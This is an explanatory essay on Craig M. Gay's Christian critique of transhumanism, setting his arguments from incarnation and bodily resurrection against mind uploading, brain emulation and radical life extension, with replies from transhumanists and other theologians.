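# Craig M. Gay's Theological Critique of Transhumanism and Mind Uploading

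## Gay, his book and the hopes he opposes

Craig M. Gay, professor of interdisciplinary studies at Regent College in Vancouver, argues that Christians cannot share the transhumanist hope of outgrowing the human body. Christians confess that God became a human being, rose from the dead in a human body and still has one. Gay concludes that God cannot intend a future in which people replace their bodies with machinery.

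Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. In *Technology and the Human Future* (2019), a conversation with John Bucher, Gay describes it more narrowly as the idea that humanity's next stage may be to "evolve out of bodies and into machinery". He replies that this "can't be true by virtue of the risen Christ". He makes the full case in *Modern Technology and the Human Future* (2018), which is mostly about more ordinary machines.

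### The author and the book

Gay came to technology from the sociology of religion. He took his doctorate at Boston University under Peter Berger, a leading twentieth-century sociologist of religion, and borrows his basic diagnosis from him. In a review of *Modern Technology and the Human Future*, Gill highlights this diagnosis, that modern societies assume the right technique can solve every human problem and that if the technique doesn't exist, someone must invent it.

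He also knows the industry at first hand. According to Bass's *A Review of Modern Technology and the Human Future*, Gay grew up in Silicon Valley in the 1960s and 1970s and worked for his father's start-up. (Bass places him at "Regent University", a Virginia institution separate from Regent College.) In Regent College's *Craig Gay on Technology*, an interview for the book's launch, Gay calls this upbringing a happy accident that gave him "a kind of insider's knowledge".

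Gay's argument goes back to *The Way of the (Modern) World*, which he published in 1998. Michael Federici, who reviewed the book for the Kirk Center, gives its thesis as "practical atheism", the idea that people may believe in God and still run their politics, business and science as though God made no difference. In a sentence that anticipates his later argument, and that Ligonier's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes, Gay wrote that modern societies conceive of the human task in the world as "mastery by way of systematic manipulation".

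Federici complained that Gay wrote only for believers, and the complaint partly applies to the 2018 book. Gay wants its first chapter to persuade "even the skeptical reader" that modern machines are diminishing people, a claim anyone could test against experience, but the remedy he offers is for Christians.

The book has five chapters. Gay starts with the harm he thinks machines are doing to attention, work and friendship. In chapter 2 he asks why technology keeps developing in the same direction, and his short answer is money. Firms automate because people, as he said in the Regent College interview, "are difficult to predict and control and they are expensive". Chapter 3 is about the outlook underlying the economics, which Gay calls the technological worldview. It is the habit of seeing the world and people as material to master and problems to engineer away. In a review of *Modern Technology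 and the Human Future* for the Helwys Society Forum, Watts describes how Gay traces this habit through Protestant ideas of mastery and the philosophy of Descartes, and how he uses Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who held that modern people see everything as raw material. In chapter 4 Gay retells the Christian story of creation, fall, redemption and final renewal, emphasizing the body, and in chapter 5 he discusses what households and churches might do. The book ends with a personal conclusion and an epilogue on the Eucharist, the Christian meal of bread and wine.

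Gay's main target throughout the book is automatic machine technology, his term for modern devices and systems built to run with as little human action as possible. Gill contrasts these machines with tools, which do nothing until somebody picks them up for some purpose. A machine in Gay's sense follows its program and takes over the choosing and the acting. Gay thinks such machinery is more likely to detract from "our ordinary embodied experience of the world" than to enhance it. Embodiment here means existing as a living body in a particular place and time, among other people.

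Gay does not object to technology as such. In *Technology vs. Humanity* (2020), on the radio programme Family Policy Matters, he defined technology as the development of practical tools and processes to improve the quality of life, and said that houses, clothing and cooked food had helped to make people human. He defined modern technology as the systematic application of scientific knowledge to practical tasks, and said he was deeply grateful for that too. Bradley's 2019 review of *Modern Technology and the Human Future* notes that Gay enjoys high-performance bicycles.

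Gay's best example of a good technology is the alphabet. The Bible commands people to love God and neighbour, and Gay reasons that such love needs someone who can stand back from the flow of life and answer for what he or she does. He follows the political philosopher Eric Voegelin in thinking that this sort of agency emerged historically, when ancient Israel came to believe that a God outside nature had spoken to it. Writing then helped because, according to the cultural historian Walter Ong, it separates the knower from the known and so makes room for reflection. Semitic peoples had devised a phonetic alphabet around 1500 BC, apparently to keep track of trade, so on this account a commercial tool ended up enlarging the human capacity for love. Gay rightly hedges the history with "appears" and "seems". In work published in 1981, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found that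 among the Vai people of Liberia, reading and writing without schooling brought only narrow changes in thinking.

In a 2022 review of *Modern Technology and the Human Future* for Reading Religion, Eddy Wu warned that readers interested in artificial intelligence may be disappointed, because Gay mentions AI systems often but as examples of automation. Transhumanism has a similar place in the book. It appears in no chapter title, and it matters to Gay as the end point of a trend that begins with much simpler devices.

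### What transhumanists hope for

Andy Crouch, who reviewed the book for Christianity Today in 2019, places transhumanism "somewhere between prediction and prescription". He also cautions against reducing it to a few ageing technologists who want to upload their brains. The movement includes people interested in reshaping their bodies or in gradually merging human thought with machine thought. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, is one of its more ambitious members, and critics keep returning to him because he has predicted dates for the changes he hopes for.

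**Radical life extension** means lengthening healthy human life far beyond its present maximum by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122, holds the record. Advocates such as the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regard ageing as damage that builds up in cells and tissues, and they propose to repair it periodically. The repairs need not be perfect at first. If medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, someone with twenty years left will have more than twenty a year later. Advocates call this point longevity escape velocity. People who reached it could still die in accidents. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects the most diligent and best-informed people to reach it around 2030. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment raises the maximum human lifespan.

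The singularity is Kurzweil's name for a coming period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues that information technology improves exponentially because engineers use each generation of machines to build the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In the 2024 book he keeps both dates and adds the prediction that microscopic robots will link people's brains to computers during the 2030s and that human intelligence will grow a millionfold by 2045.

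Kurzweil hoped for more than greater intelligence. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn (2017), in *God in the Machine*, quotes an earlier book in which he promised that humanity would "change the nature of mortality in a post-biological future". *The Singularity*, an article in the journal *Cosmos and History*, connects such hopes with theosis, the old Christian teaching that human beings can become godlike, though in Kurzweil's version our posthuman offspring complete the process.

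**Mind uploading** is copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy, runs there. Neuroscientists call the technical side of it whole brain emulation, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, lay out the steps:

1. Scan the brain. Researchers record the activity of its neurons in the living animal. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes.
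2. Model it. Each neuron becomes a set of equations. In the simplest version the neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, and in fuller versions the equations follow the channels in its membrane. Researchers then adjust the model until its activity matches their recordings.
3. Run the model, with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensation and carry out movement.

Emulation researchers call this last coupling "embodiment" too, though they mean something much thinner than Gay does.

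Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the right outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that never got into the diary, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Kurzweil has long wanted his dead father back, and the 2024 book includes a conversation with a chatbot built from his father's writings, which is a simulation by this definition.

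Kurzweil would prefer to scan living brains using microscopic robots in their blood vessels. In 2005 he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for successful uploading, and in 2024 he predicted that a living person's memories and personality would be copied in the early 2040s.

Mind uploading assumes that a person is a pattern of information. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil telling *Rolling Stone* that "a person is a mind file" and that the trouble is "we have no backup". The argument for this view is that the body's atoms are replaced while the person remains, as a ripple in a stream keeps its shape while water flows through it. The person must therefore be the pattern, and a pattern can exist in more than one material. Burdett and Leung, in *The Machine in the Ghost*, trace the assumption to a more general belief among transhumanists that reality fundamentally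 consists of information.

The turnover of matter shows that a person can outlast any particular atoms, but not that a person can outlast the living body that keeps replacing them, as uploading requires. Also, if a scan leaves the original unharmed, two people wake up with the same memories, and the one in the old body will still die. Kurzweil sees this problem and leans towards gradual replacement, in which artificial parts take over from the brain bit by bit and a second person never appears.

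Brain emulation is furthest along in very small animals. In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), puts the count at 166,691 neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of more than 127,000 fly neurons, all of the simple threshold kind, that got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined a replica of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports. The largest human map at this resolution covers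 about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and by 2025 people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody has yet recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that emulations of insect-sized brains could arrive within the decade, and projects that the cost of mapping will fall towards a dollar a neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $86 billion. In November 2026 a Stanford group announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, to be trained on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Given these figures, Kurzweil's date of the early 2040s looks optimistic. Even a perfect emulation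 would not settle whether the pattern view is right, and Zanichelli and colleagues expressly set aside whether consciousness or personality would survive the transfer.

### Incarnation, resurrection and Gnosticism

Gay answers these hopes with long-established Christian doctrines. One is the incarnation, the belief that God the Son became a human being with a human body. The Gospel of John describes this as the Word becoming flesh, and in 451 the Council of Chalcedon adopted the formula most churches still use, that Christ is one person, fully divine and fully human. Gay stresses that the incarnation is permanent. In Christian teaching, Jesus remained human after returning to heaven.

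Bodily resurrection is the Christian hope that God will raise the dead in transformed bodies, as he raised Jesus. It differs from the survival of a soul without a body, though many Christians believe in both, and from resuscitation, since a resuscitated person dies again. The apostle Paul compared the present body to a seed and the risen one to the plant that grows from it. The Gospels also describe a risen body that is both the same and changed. Jesus still has his wounds and eats fish, as Crouch points out, but he also appears in a locked room.

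Gnosticism covers a number of ancient movements, most active in the second and third centuries, that sought escape from the material world through saving knowledge (*gnosis* in Greek). In a typical Gnostic myth, a lesser, ignorant power made the physical world, some people carry a divine spark, and a messenger from above brings the knowledge that will return the spark home. Some of these groups taught that Christ only seemed to have a body. The movements varied so much that historians disagree about whether a single name fits them all. Irenaeus, bishop of Lyon, wrote the best-known early Christian reply around the year 180, and Watts observes that Gay relies heavily on him in chapter 4. Critics also use "gnosticism", in lower case, for a modern outlook they liken to those movements, and Gay applies the term to the technological worldview.

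## Why Gay calls the technological outlook gnostic

Gay's charge of gnosticism comes at the end of a causal story about machines, money and the way modern people see the world. He tells most of it in the first three chapters of his book. Some of its steps are well supported by evidence, while others rest mainly on the philosophers he cites.

### From machines to the body

Gay's argument starts with automatic machines. He thinks that people who hand over a task to a machine also lose the skill that went with it, because they no longer learn by doing. Research on pilots partly supports him. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots still handled the controls well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. Their manual skills had held up better than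 their cognitive skills, which is not quite the loss of bodily engagement that Gay emphasizes.

In an online *Book Review*, J. W. Wartick objects that people freed from basic tasks may take up things they have never tried. The history of work supports this. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Gay could reply that many of those jobs are done sitting at a screen.

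Gay then asks what keeps automation going, and borrows two terms from physics. He uses "momentum" for the growing force of technological change over the last 150 years and "inertia" for its steady direction towards automation. He explains both largely by money. Investors want a return, so firms must keep growing, and Wu quotes Gay's inference that technological development often seems to have "no final purpose beyond that of simply delivering 'more'". Gay, a former administrator, told Bucher, for example, that a college that teaches online needs fewer teachers and no real campus, so administrators feel a constant push to put a screen between teacher and student.

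Economic history gives this step some support. Robert Allen has argued that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap, so it was worth inventing machines to replace workers, though other historians dispute his wage figures. But profit doesn't always lead away from the body. Firms sell whatever people will pay for, including dance classes and the road bike that Gay loves. Automation doesn't require capitalists either. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet its leaders imported American assembly lines and time-and-motion methods. Crouch takes Gay to mean that technology serves "the economy or the state", which covers the Soviet case but weakens the claim that capitalism in particular is to blame.

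Money also affects how people see things, since a price makes a forest comparable with a car park. Gay calls the resulting outlook the "mechanical world picture", a term from the American historian Lewis Mumford, and also "enframing", a term from Heidegger. In a 1953 lecture, Heidegger used the Rhine as an example. An old wooden bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was, whereas a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Under enframing, everything appears as stock waiting for use, and Heidegger thought the phrase "human resources" showed that people were beginning to appear that way too.

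The example is vivid, but it is hard to know what would count against the general claim. An engineer who measures the Rhine's flow for work may also swim in it. Gay also thinks that people who assume they can master reality implicitly assume that "no mysterious and/or incalculable forces" affect their affairs, which leaves no room for God. But the habit of mastery at most makes God easier to forget, because Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton believed in both mechanical explanation and God, and Gay himself traces part of the modern outlook to Protestants who felt a religious duty to improve the world.

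It is also unclear whether the technological outlook or the machines came first. Mumford held that a change of mind preceded modern machinery. His best-known evidence was the clock, which medieval monks used to keep their hours of prayer and from which townspeople learned to think of time as something to count and save. Gay accepts this order. In the Regent College interview he said that the drift away from embodied life "flows out of our own distorted understanding of what the world is". Yet he also argues, as Bass reports, that machines are making people more machine-like. Both can be true if the outlook and the machines reinforce each other. In a 2019 review, Bob Trube quotes Gay citing the philosopher Charles Taylor, who called the modern "instrumental stance" overdetermined, meaning that it has several independent sources. Mutual reinforcement with several sources is more believable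 than a single chain of causes, but it is also harder to stop. Wartick points out that if the outlook is as widespread as Gay thinks, slowing technology down may be impossible.

The last step is that people who see nature as material to improve will sooner or later see their bodies the same way, since bodies are part of nature. Descartes made this connection as early as 1637. In the *Discourse on the Method*, he hoped that people would become, as it were, masters and owners of nature, and immediately added the hope that medicine would free them from countless diseases and perhaps from the weakness of old age.

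Still, treating the body as a mechanism need not lead anyone to abandon it. A surgeon who replaces a hip treats the joint as a faulty part, but does so to help the patient walk. To go from repairing the body to leaving it, people must also believe that they are something other than their bodies. Gay uses the word "gnosticism" to identify that belief.

### The charge and its target

Bass reports that Gay "classifies the technological worldview as a species of gnosticism", which is a much broader charge than a criticism of transhumanists. Bass explains that Gnostics regarded time and space as enemies insofar as they limit human movement, and that Silicon Valley likewise offers salvation from the constraints of the body. Christian Humanist Profiles, a podcast that interviewed Gay in 2019, also lists Gnosticism and corporate capitalism among the things Gay resists in his book. Gay himself is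 sometimes more careful, writing that "some of the thinking" behind modern technology is almost entirely at odds with biblical religion.

Gay puts some of the blame on Christians. Watts quotes his complaint that churches have given in to modern technology partly through a "mistaken 'otherworldliness'". The Christian Post's *Technology challenges to the Church* quotes him saying, similarly, that churches "seem to have forgotten the centrality of embodied human existence" in the gospel. A Christian who thinks of salvation as the soul leaving the body for heaven will find little to object to in a technology that promises the same escape from the body.

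It is less clear which transhumanists Gay has in mind. Gill lists the thinkers he draws on most, including Heidegger, Mumford, Berger, the Canadian philosopher George Grant, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and, more recently, Sherry Turkle and Albert Borgmann. None of them is a transhumanist. Gill, Bass, Watts, Wu and Bradley do not report Gay discussing Kurzweil or any other transhumanist by name. Crouch describes the movement at some length, but his account comes from Jacob Shatzer's *Transhumanism and the Image of God*, which he was reviewing alongside Gay's book. When Gay rejected a "transhumanist thesis" in the conversation with Bucher, he didn't say whose thesis it was. Calling Kurzweil a gnostic therefore applies Gay's argument rather than reporting his own verdict.

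### Comparing transhumanism with ancient Gnosticism

The ancient gnostic movements taught that the material world was bad or botched, that a divine spark was trapped in the body, and that saving knowledge would let it escape. Mind uploading is the transhumanist proposal that most closely resembles these beliefs.

Many Gnostics believed that the God of Genesis was the lesser power that made the world. Supporters of mind uploading don't believe in such a maker, but they too think the body is poorly made. In *AI: A Systematic Theology of a Neo-Gnostic Movement*, the theologian Michael Horton (2026) cites the belief, shared by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, that flesh and blood will always be at a disadvantage to engineered systems, however much people improve their DNA. But they object to biology, not to matter itself as the Gnostics did. Kurzweil hopes that intelligence will eventually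 spread through the universe and turn its matter into computers.

The nearest thing to the gnostic divine spark is the pattern of information that uploaders identify with the person. Jeffrey Pugh, in *The Disappearing Human* (2017), denies that the two match, because transhumanists do not believe that a divine spirit within is the essence of a human being. The two also differ in origin, since the spark fell into a body from a higher realm, while the pattern forms in a brain as a child grows, touches things and learns to talk. But on both views the real person can leave the body without losing anything essential.

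The Gnostic idea of saving knowledge is the weakest parallel. For Gnostics, learning one's true origin was itself what saved a person. Horton sees something similar in the transhumanist idea that death is a technical problem that more information will solve. He also cites the writer Erik Davis, who notes that some Gnostics taught secret words and hand signs to get the soul past demonic gatekeepers after death, and regards this knowledge as a kind of spiritual technology. But a person wouldn't have to know anything to be uploaded. The procedure would work as well for someone who had never heard of a neuron as for a neuroscientist, just as penicillin works on patients who don't know what it is.

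Escape from the body is the part of the gnostic comparison that fits transhumanism best. Pugh says that transhumanism does not replicate ancient Gnosticism, but he finds that both end in a departure from the body. He quotes the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who speculated that people may one day think of biological life as an extended childhood before "the real life that follows in cyberspace". Pugh places this view at the extreme end of the movement.

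*The Desire to Upload* (2023), a Boston University dissertation, separates biological life extension from replacing the body with machinery and from reproducing the mind in a computer. The biological approach has almost nothing Gnostic about it. Repairing cells and tissues makes sense only if a living body is worth keeping. The approach frees no divine spark, relies on ordinary medical knowledge, and keeps the patient in the body for longer than anyone before. An ancient Gnostic would have seen this as prolonging the spirit's imprisonment. Artificial organs are harder to classify, since a person with a mechanical heart is still a living body and nobody can say at which replacement that would stop being true.

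People who want to live much longer do treat a limit as a fault, which is one feature of the outlook Gay attacks. Horton quotes the Transhumanist Manifesto's line that "Aging is a disease". But the doctors who eradicated smallpox also refused to accept a limit, and that standard would make them gnostics as well. Since Gay grants that medical technology saves lives, he needs a different objection to life extension.

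A looser sense of the word might supply one. Voegelin, whom Gay follows on ancient Israel, applied the term "gnosticism" to modern movements such as communism, whose members tried to achieve by their own efforts, within history, the perfection that Christians expect from God. This has little to do with leaving the body, and Voegelin later thought he had given too much weight to gnosticism and too little to other sources, such as apocalyptic writing. VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines* calls transhumanism's ancestors "very 'Gnostic' indeed" but also traces its ideals to Christian millenarianism, the expectation of a future age of peace under Christ's rule. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, treats the movement as a survival of Christian ideology without its openly religious character. These diagnoses conflict less than they seem to, because they help explain different parts of transhumanism.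 The hope that history will soon reach a turning point, after which no one will die, has clear Christian roots, while the comparison with Gnosticism helps explain the impatience with flesh.

### What transhumanists reply

Most transhumanists are materialists and would reject the label "gnostic" for that reason alone. Max More, a philosopher who helped found the modern movement, has described transhumanism as a philosophy of life that rejects faith, worship and the supernatural. Gay's own description of the technological worldview makes this objection harder to answer. According to Gill, Gay presents it as the belief that only matter exists and that nature and people have only instrumental value. Gnostics believed in much besides matter, so the two outlooks could agree only about the value of matter.

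Some theologians have argued that transhumanists do share the Gnostic view of the body, because they believe a person is information. On that belief, the body is a container, and uploaders speak of extracting its contents much as Gnostics spoke of freeing the divine spark. The digital world then takes the place of heaven, even for people who say they don't believe in one. Still, someone can hold that a mind could run on several materials without thinking any of them worthless, just as a tune can be played on a piano or a violin. But a pianist who thinks this way has no reason to keep a particular piano if a better one comes along, and an uploader has no more reason to keep a body.

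One can think of people as information without reaching this conclusion. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that human beings are made of information, yet he regards transhumanist claims as fanciful. Thomas Aquinas taught that the soul is the form of the body, which makes particular matter into a particular living person. Such a form is information of a kind, but its natural place is in a body. The problem is the further claim that the information can be separated from the body and the person will go with it.

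A second reply is that no upload would be bodiless. It would need computers, cooling and a lot of electricity, and it could have a simulated body. In his 1999 transhumanist FAQ, Nick Bostrom complained that critics picture uploading as something only "neurotic body-loathers" could want, and he promised that uploads could enjoy food, drink and sex. This is a good answer to the charge that uploaders want to be pure spirits, but it does less to meet Gay's objection, since a simulated body is not embodiment in his sense. A server has a location, but nobody would say that the person running on it lives there the way a family lives in a house. The designers of a simulated world could also switch off distance, illness and tiredness, which are among the limits that make people depend on one another.

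Pugh adds a biological argument, drawing on the neuroscientist Candace Pert. She showed that neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that affect mood, act on cells throughout the body, and that immune cells make some of them. A copy of the brain's wiring would therefore leave out part of what shapes a person's feelings. This makes uploading harder but doesn't rule it out, since engineers could try to model the rest of the body too. Theologians who write about disability raise a more troubling case. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities have no language and may know others mainly through touch, by being held, washed and fed. If what matters about a person is the information that supports memory and reasoning, it is hard to see what an upload would preserve for them. A transhumanist might offer to supply the missing abilities, but the family might well wonder whether the result was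 the same person.

In a third reply, which Horton quotes, More says that transhumanists don't deny the body and typically want "to choose its form and be able to inhabit different bodies". Horton answers that this only deepens the suspicion that bodies have become suits in a wardrobe. That seems right about uploading, since "inhabit" implies an occupant distinct from the body. But his answer would be unfair to someone who only wants a healthier version of the body they have.

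Horton's wider case is weaker. He admits that there is no direct historical link between the ancient movements and transhumanism, and he relies on similarities in doctrine. But he finds these similarities nearly everywhere, in Plato, Hinduism, Spinoza, video games and the slogan "My body, my choice", so the comparison no longer distinguishes gnostic ideas from others. He also cites Descartes's evil demon, a deceiver who might be faking the whole physical world, as a source for the idea that reality is a simulation. Descartes raised that doubt to remove it, and concluded that the physical world is real. Although Horton and Gay both use the word "gnostic", they disagree about what has gone wrong and describe different opponents. On Gill's account, Gay thinks that modern people live in a disenchanted world of mere matter. Horton says that modernity "is not disenchanted" and that the magician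 survives in the technology guru.

Christian transhumanists say the charge of gnosticism applies to popular Christianity instead. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Christ & Pop Culture* raises the possibility that the movement is a rejection of "the Gnosticism it has found lurking in popular Christianity". The association affirms the renewal of the body and of creation, so criticism of people who want to be rid of their bodies does not apply to it. Gay would concede part of the point, since he has also accused the churches of otherworldliness. He and the Christian transhumanists disagree about how much of the body's renewal people should try to bring about with machines.

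## Bodily resurrection against uploading and life extension

Gay and the Christian transhumanists agree that God will renew the body. Gay's case against leaving it behind rests on the Christian belief that Jesus rose bodily from the dead and that Christians will be raised in a similar way.

### The argument from the risen Christ

Gay gives the argument most compactly in his conversation with Bucher, and Gill and Bass find the same elements in his book. Set out in order, the steps are:

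1. God made the material world and called it good.
2. In the incarnation, God became a human being with a body.
3. God raised Christ in a human body, and Christ still has one.
4. The risen Christ shows what God wants people to become.
5. So God does not intend a bodiless future for human beings.

The goodness of the world proves little by itself, since a good thing may still be a stage on the way to something better. Gay thinks the incarnation adds an "incredible, astonishing endorsement" of the created order and that the resurrection amplifies it. Christians also believe that Jesus took his body with him when he ascended to heaven, which rules out a possible transhumanist reply that God used a human body for about thirty years and then had no more need of it.

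Gay extends his argument from Christ to everyone else with Paul's image of first fruits, the part of the harvest that Israelites offered to God before eating the rest. If Christ's resurrection is the first of a harvest, other people will rise in bodies too, and a human race that evolves into machinery has gone the wrong way. Gay also applies this conclusion to much less ambitious devices, writing that technology moving away from ordinary embodied existence is "at odds with God's purposes for his world".

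The step about Christ as a pattern needs some defence, because Jesus was also an unmarried Jewish man who spoke Aramaic, and nobody thinks God wants everyone to share those traits. Gay includes the body in the pattern because he thinks people need it in order to love. Watts quotes him calling it the "very means by which and in which our spirits are enabled" to love God and neighbour. But most Christians believe that angels love God without bodies, so the claim has to be about human love in particular.

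In the Family Policy Matters interview, Gay argued against permanently online churches, saying that the church's future "lies in more embodiment, not less". He added that Christians look forward to "our glorious embodiment" in a redeemed creation. The word "more" fits his broad sense of embodiment, since people can be more or less present to one another.

Other Christians draw a different conclusion from the same belief about Christ. Micah Redding, in *Christianity as Transcendent Humanism*, says that early Christians insisted on Christ's human body in heaven because discarding it would have meant that humanity could not live up to God's purposes. For Redding, the ascension shows how far God intends human beings to advance. Gay's premises are reasons against leaving the body, but they leave open how powerful an embodied human may become.

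### Suffering, medicine and longer life

Radical life extension need not compete with resurrection, because someone could live to 150 and still hope that God would raise her afterwards. If Gay objects to life extension, his objection comes from his use of Martin Luther's theology of the cross.

In the Heidelberg Disputation of 1518, Luther criticised theologians who expect to find God in power and success. Christianity Today (2013) quotes him as saying that a true theologian understands God "through suffering and the cross". He reasoned that God had made himself known in a dying man, where nobody would have thought to look. According to Christianity Today (2020), he also warned believers against reading their own suffering as a sign of what God thinks of them.

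According to Watts, Gay concludes from this that loving one's neighbour often means relieving suffering, but that suffering is also where "the living God often chooses to meet us". These claims are compatible. People may show great kindness after an earthquake, but that is no reason to want earthquakes. Luther also saw no conflict between the claims. When plague reached Wittenberg in 1527, he stayed to care for the sick, and he told his readers to take medicine, fumigate their houses and avoid places where nobody needed them.

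Gay therefore values medicine as a way of loving people. His reservations about diagnostic machines concern their effect on doctors' skills. Crouch goes further when he says that the road to perfection lies through "a voluntary embrace of limits, suffering, and death". But that embrace has to be voluntary. Jesus accepted his own death but healed other people, so a doctor who accepts limits on a patient's behalf is not imitating him.

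The best evidence of Gay's view on life extension is Trube's summary. According to it, people use technology to evade the weakness of their bodies and the reality of death, and the hope of resurrection delivers them from their own attempts to save or extend their lives. This is an objection to relying on technology for something only God can give, and it implies no maximum age. Vaccines, clean water and antibiotics have helped to more than double average life expectancy worldwide since 1900. The prophet Isaiah imagines a renewed Jerusalem where a person who dies at a hundred will seem young.

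So Gay's argument seems to allow a drug against ageing if people take it as they would take a heart drug, and to count against it when they want it as a substitute for resurrection. This distinction is hard to apply. A man taking pills for his blood pressure may be just as afraid of death as a woman who has paid a company to freeze her corpse, and doctors and regulators could not decide what to permit based on what each person hopes for.

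### One woman, three futures

Ruth, a hypothetical seventy-year-old, might take a drug that gives her thirty more healthy years. Engineers might instead scan her brain and run the scan in a robot, or she might die and wait for God to raise her. Gay does not use this example, and the last column follows traditional Christian teaching.

| | The drug | The robot | The resurrection body |
|---|---|---|---|
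| What continues? | Ruth's living body and everything that depends on it | The information in her brain, if the scan is good enough | Ruth herself, though Christians disagree about how |
| What changes? | The speed at which she ages | Her whole body, and possibly who is there | Her body, which can no longer decay or die |
| Who brings it about? | Researchers and doctors | Engineers | God |
| Does she pass through death? | No, she postpones it | The original Ruth dies, during the scan or later | Yes, unless she is alive when Christ returns |

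The robot is a difficult case for Gay because it has a body. It stands in Ruth's kitchen and can hold her grandson's hand, which gives it at least some of what Gay values in embodiment. To exclude it, he needs the stronger claim he makes to Bucher, that Christ remains "a fully human being in a human body". He then has to explain what makes a body human, and the resurrection makes that harder. Paul writes that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that people will not marry after the resurrection. A body that never ages and has no children is in some ways further from ordinary life than Ruth's would be at a hundred on her drug.

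Scholars also disagree about what Paul meant when he called the risen body "spiritual". N. T. Wright thinks he meant a physical body that God's Spirit animates. Dale Martin argues that he meant a body without flesh, made of spirit, which many ancient people regarded as a very fine kind of matter. Wright's reading suits Gay much better because it lets him say that God transforms the body Ruth already has, whereas the robot was never her body.

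Even so, a big enough transformation might make someone a different person. The theologian Amos Yong finds it hard to imagine that a person with Down's syndrome would be the same person without the extra chromosome. Nancy Eiesland, who wrote about disability from her own experience, argued from the wounds of the risen Jesus that resurrection does not erase disabled bodies. Others reply that his wounds must have healed into scars, since he could hardly have walked and broken bread with fresh nail wounds. On that view, God could heal a disability and still preserve the life it had shaped.

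### Whom the argument binds

An argument from the risen Christ won't persuade people who don't believe in him. In *The Desire to Upload*, Seth Villegas cites a survey by the sociologist James Hughes in which 62% of transhumanists called themselves atheist or agnostic and 24% religious or spiritual. Gay's argument can therefore persuade at most a sizeable minority of the movement, and not all of them are Christians.

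Gay overstates his case, even for Christians. He told Bucher that "we know that such a thing can't be true", but a doctrine about what God intends does not determine what engineers can build. If a working emulation of Ruth were running in a robot tomorrow, no church would have to change its creed. Christians would have to deny that this was humanity's destiny and decide how to treat the robot.

Mercer (2020), in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, thinks Christianity is flexible enough to welcome uploads. He borrows Philip Hefner's idea that human beings are "created cocreators" through whom God goes on creating, so an upload could be God's creature as well as an engineer's. As a precedent, he cites Paul's dispute with opponents who wanted Gentile men to be circumcised before they could belong fully to the church. Paul answered that God's grace required no alteration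 of the body. Mercer admits that the Gentiles, unlike uploads, were unquestionably human, and he leaves open whether uploads would have free will. But Gay could accept Mercer's conclusion and still object to uploading, because a church could baptise an upload and still advise people against the procedure.

Christian beliefs about the dead create a further difficulty. The Catholic Church and most Reformed churches teach that the soul survives between death and resurrection. Seventh-day Adventists believe that the dead are unconscious until God raises them, and Luther often described death as a sleep. Aquinas held that the soul survives but wrote that "my soul is not I", so Ruth would be incomplete, at best, until she had her body back. Anyone who believes in a surviving soul must accept that something of a person can exist without a body. They can still argue against uploading that this condition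 is temporary and that God means to end it.

### Copies, and minds that need bodies

The copy problem gives Gay some support that does not depend on Christianity. Suppose engineers run Ruth's scan in two robots. Both remember her childhood, and neither has the better claim to be her. They cannot both be Ruth, because they are distinct from each other. Having all her memories is therefore not enough to make something Ruth, even if the engineers build only one robot. Bernard Williams made a similar argument in the 1950s. Villegas reaches a similar conclusion about people reconstructed from data after death, calling them "recreations rather than true resurrections".

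Derek Parfit accepted that a copy might not be the same person but denied that this matters very much. In 1984 he argued that having someone carry on your memories and plans is about as good as surviving. This might not comfort Ruth as she watches the robot from her hospital bed.

The problem also affects the bodily resurrection that Gay defends. Villegas asks whether the person God raises is "simply a new recreation of the old person". Jesus' body had been in the tomb for less than three days, but most bodies rot or burn, leaving God very little to transform. Peter van Inwagen, a Christian philosopher, compared raising such a body to a monastery's claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's handwriting. The monks admit that the manuscript burned in 457, but say that God recreated it the following year. Van Inwagen answered that even God could only have made a perfect copy, because Augustine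 never touched the new manuscript. He suggested that God might secretly preserve people's real corpses and leave replicas to decay.

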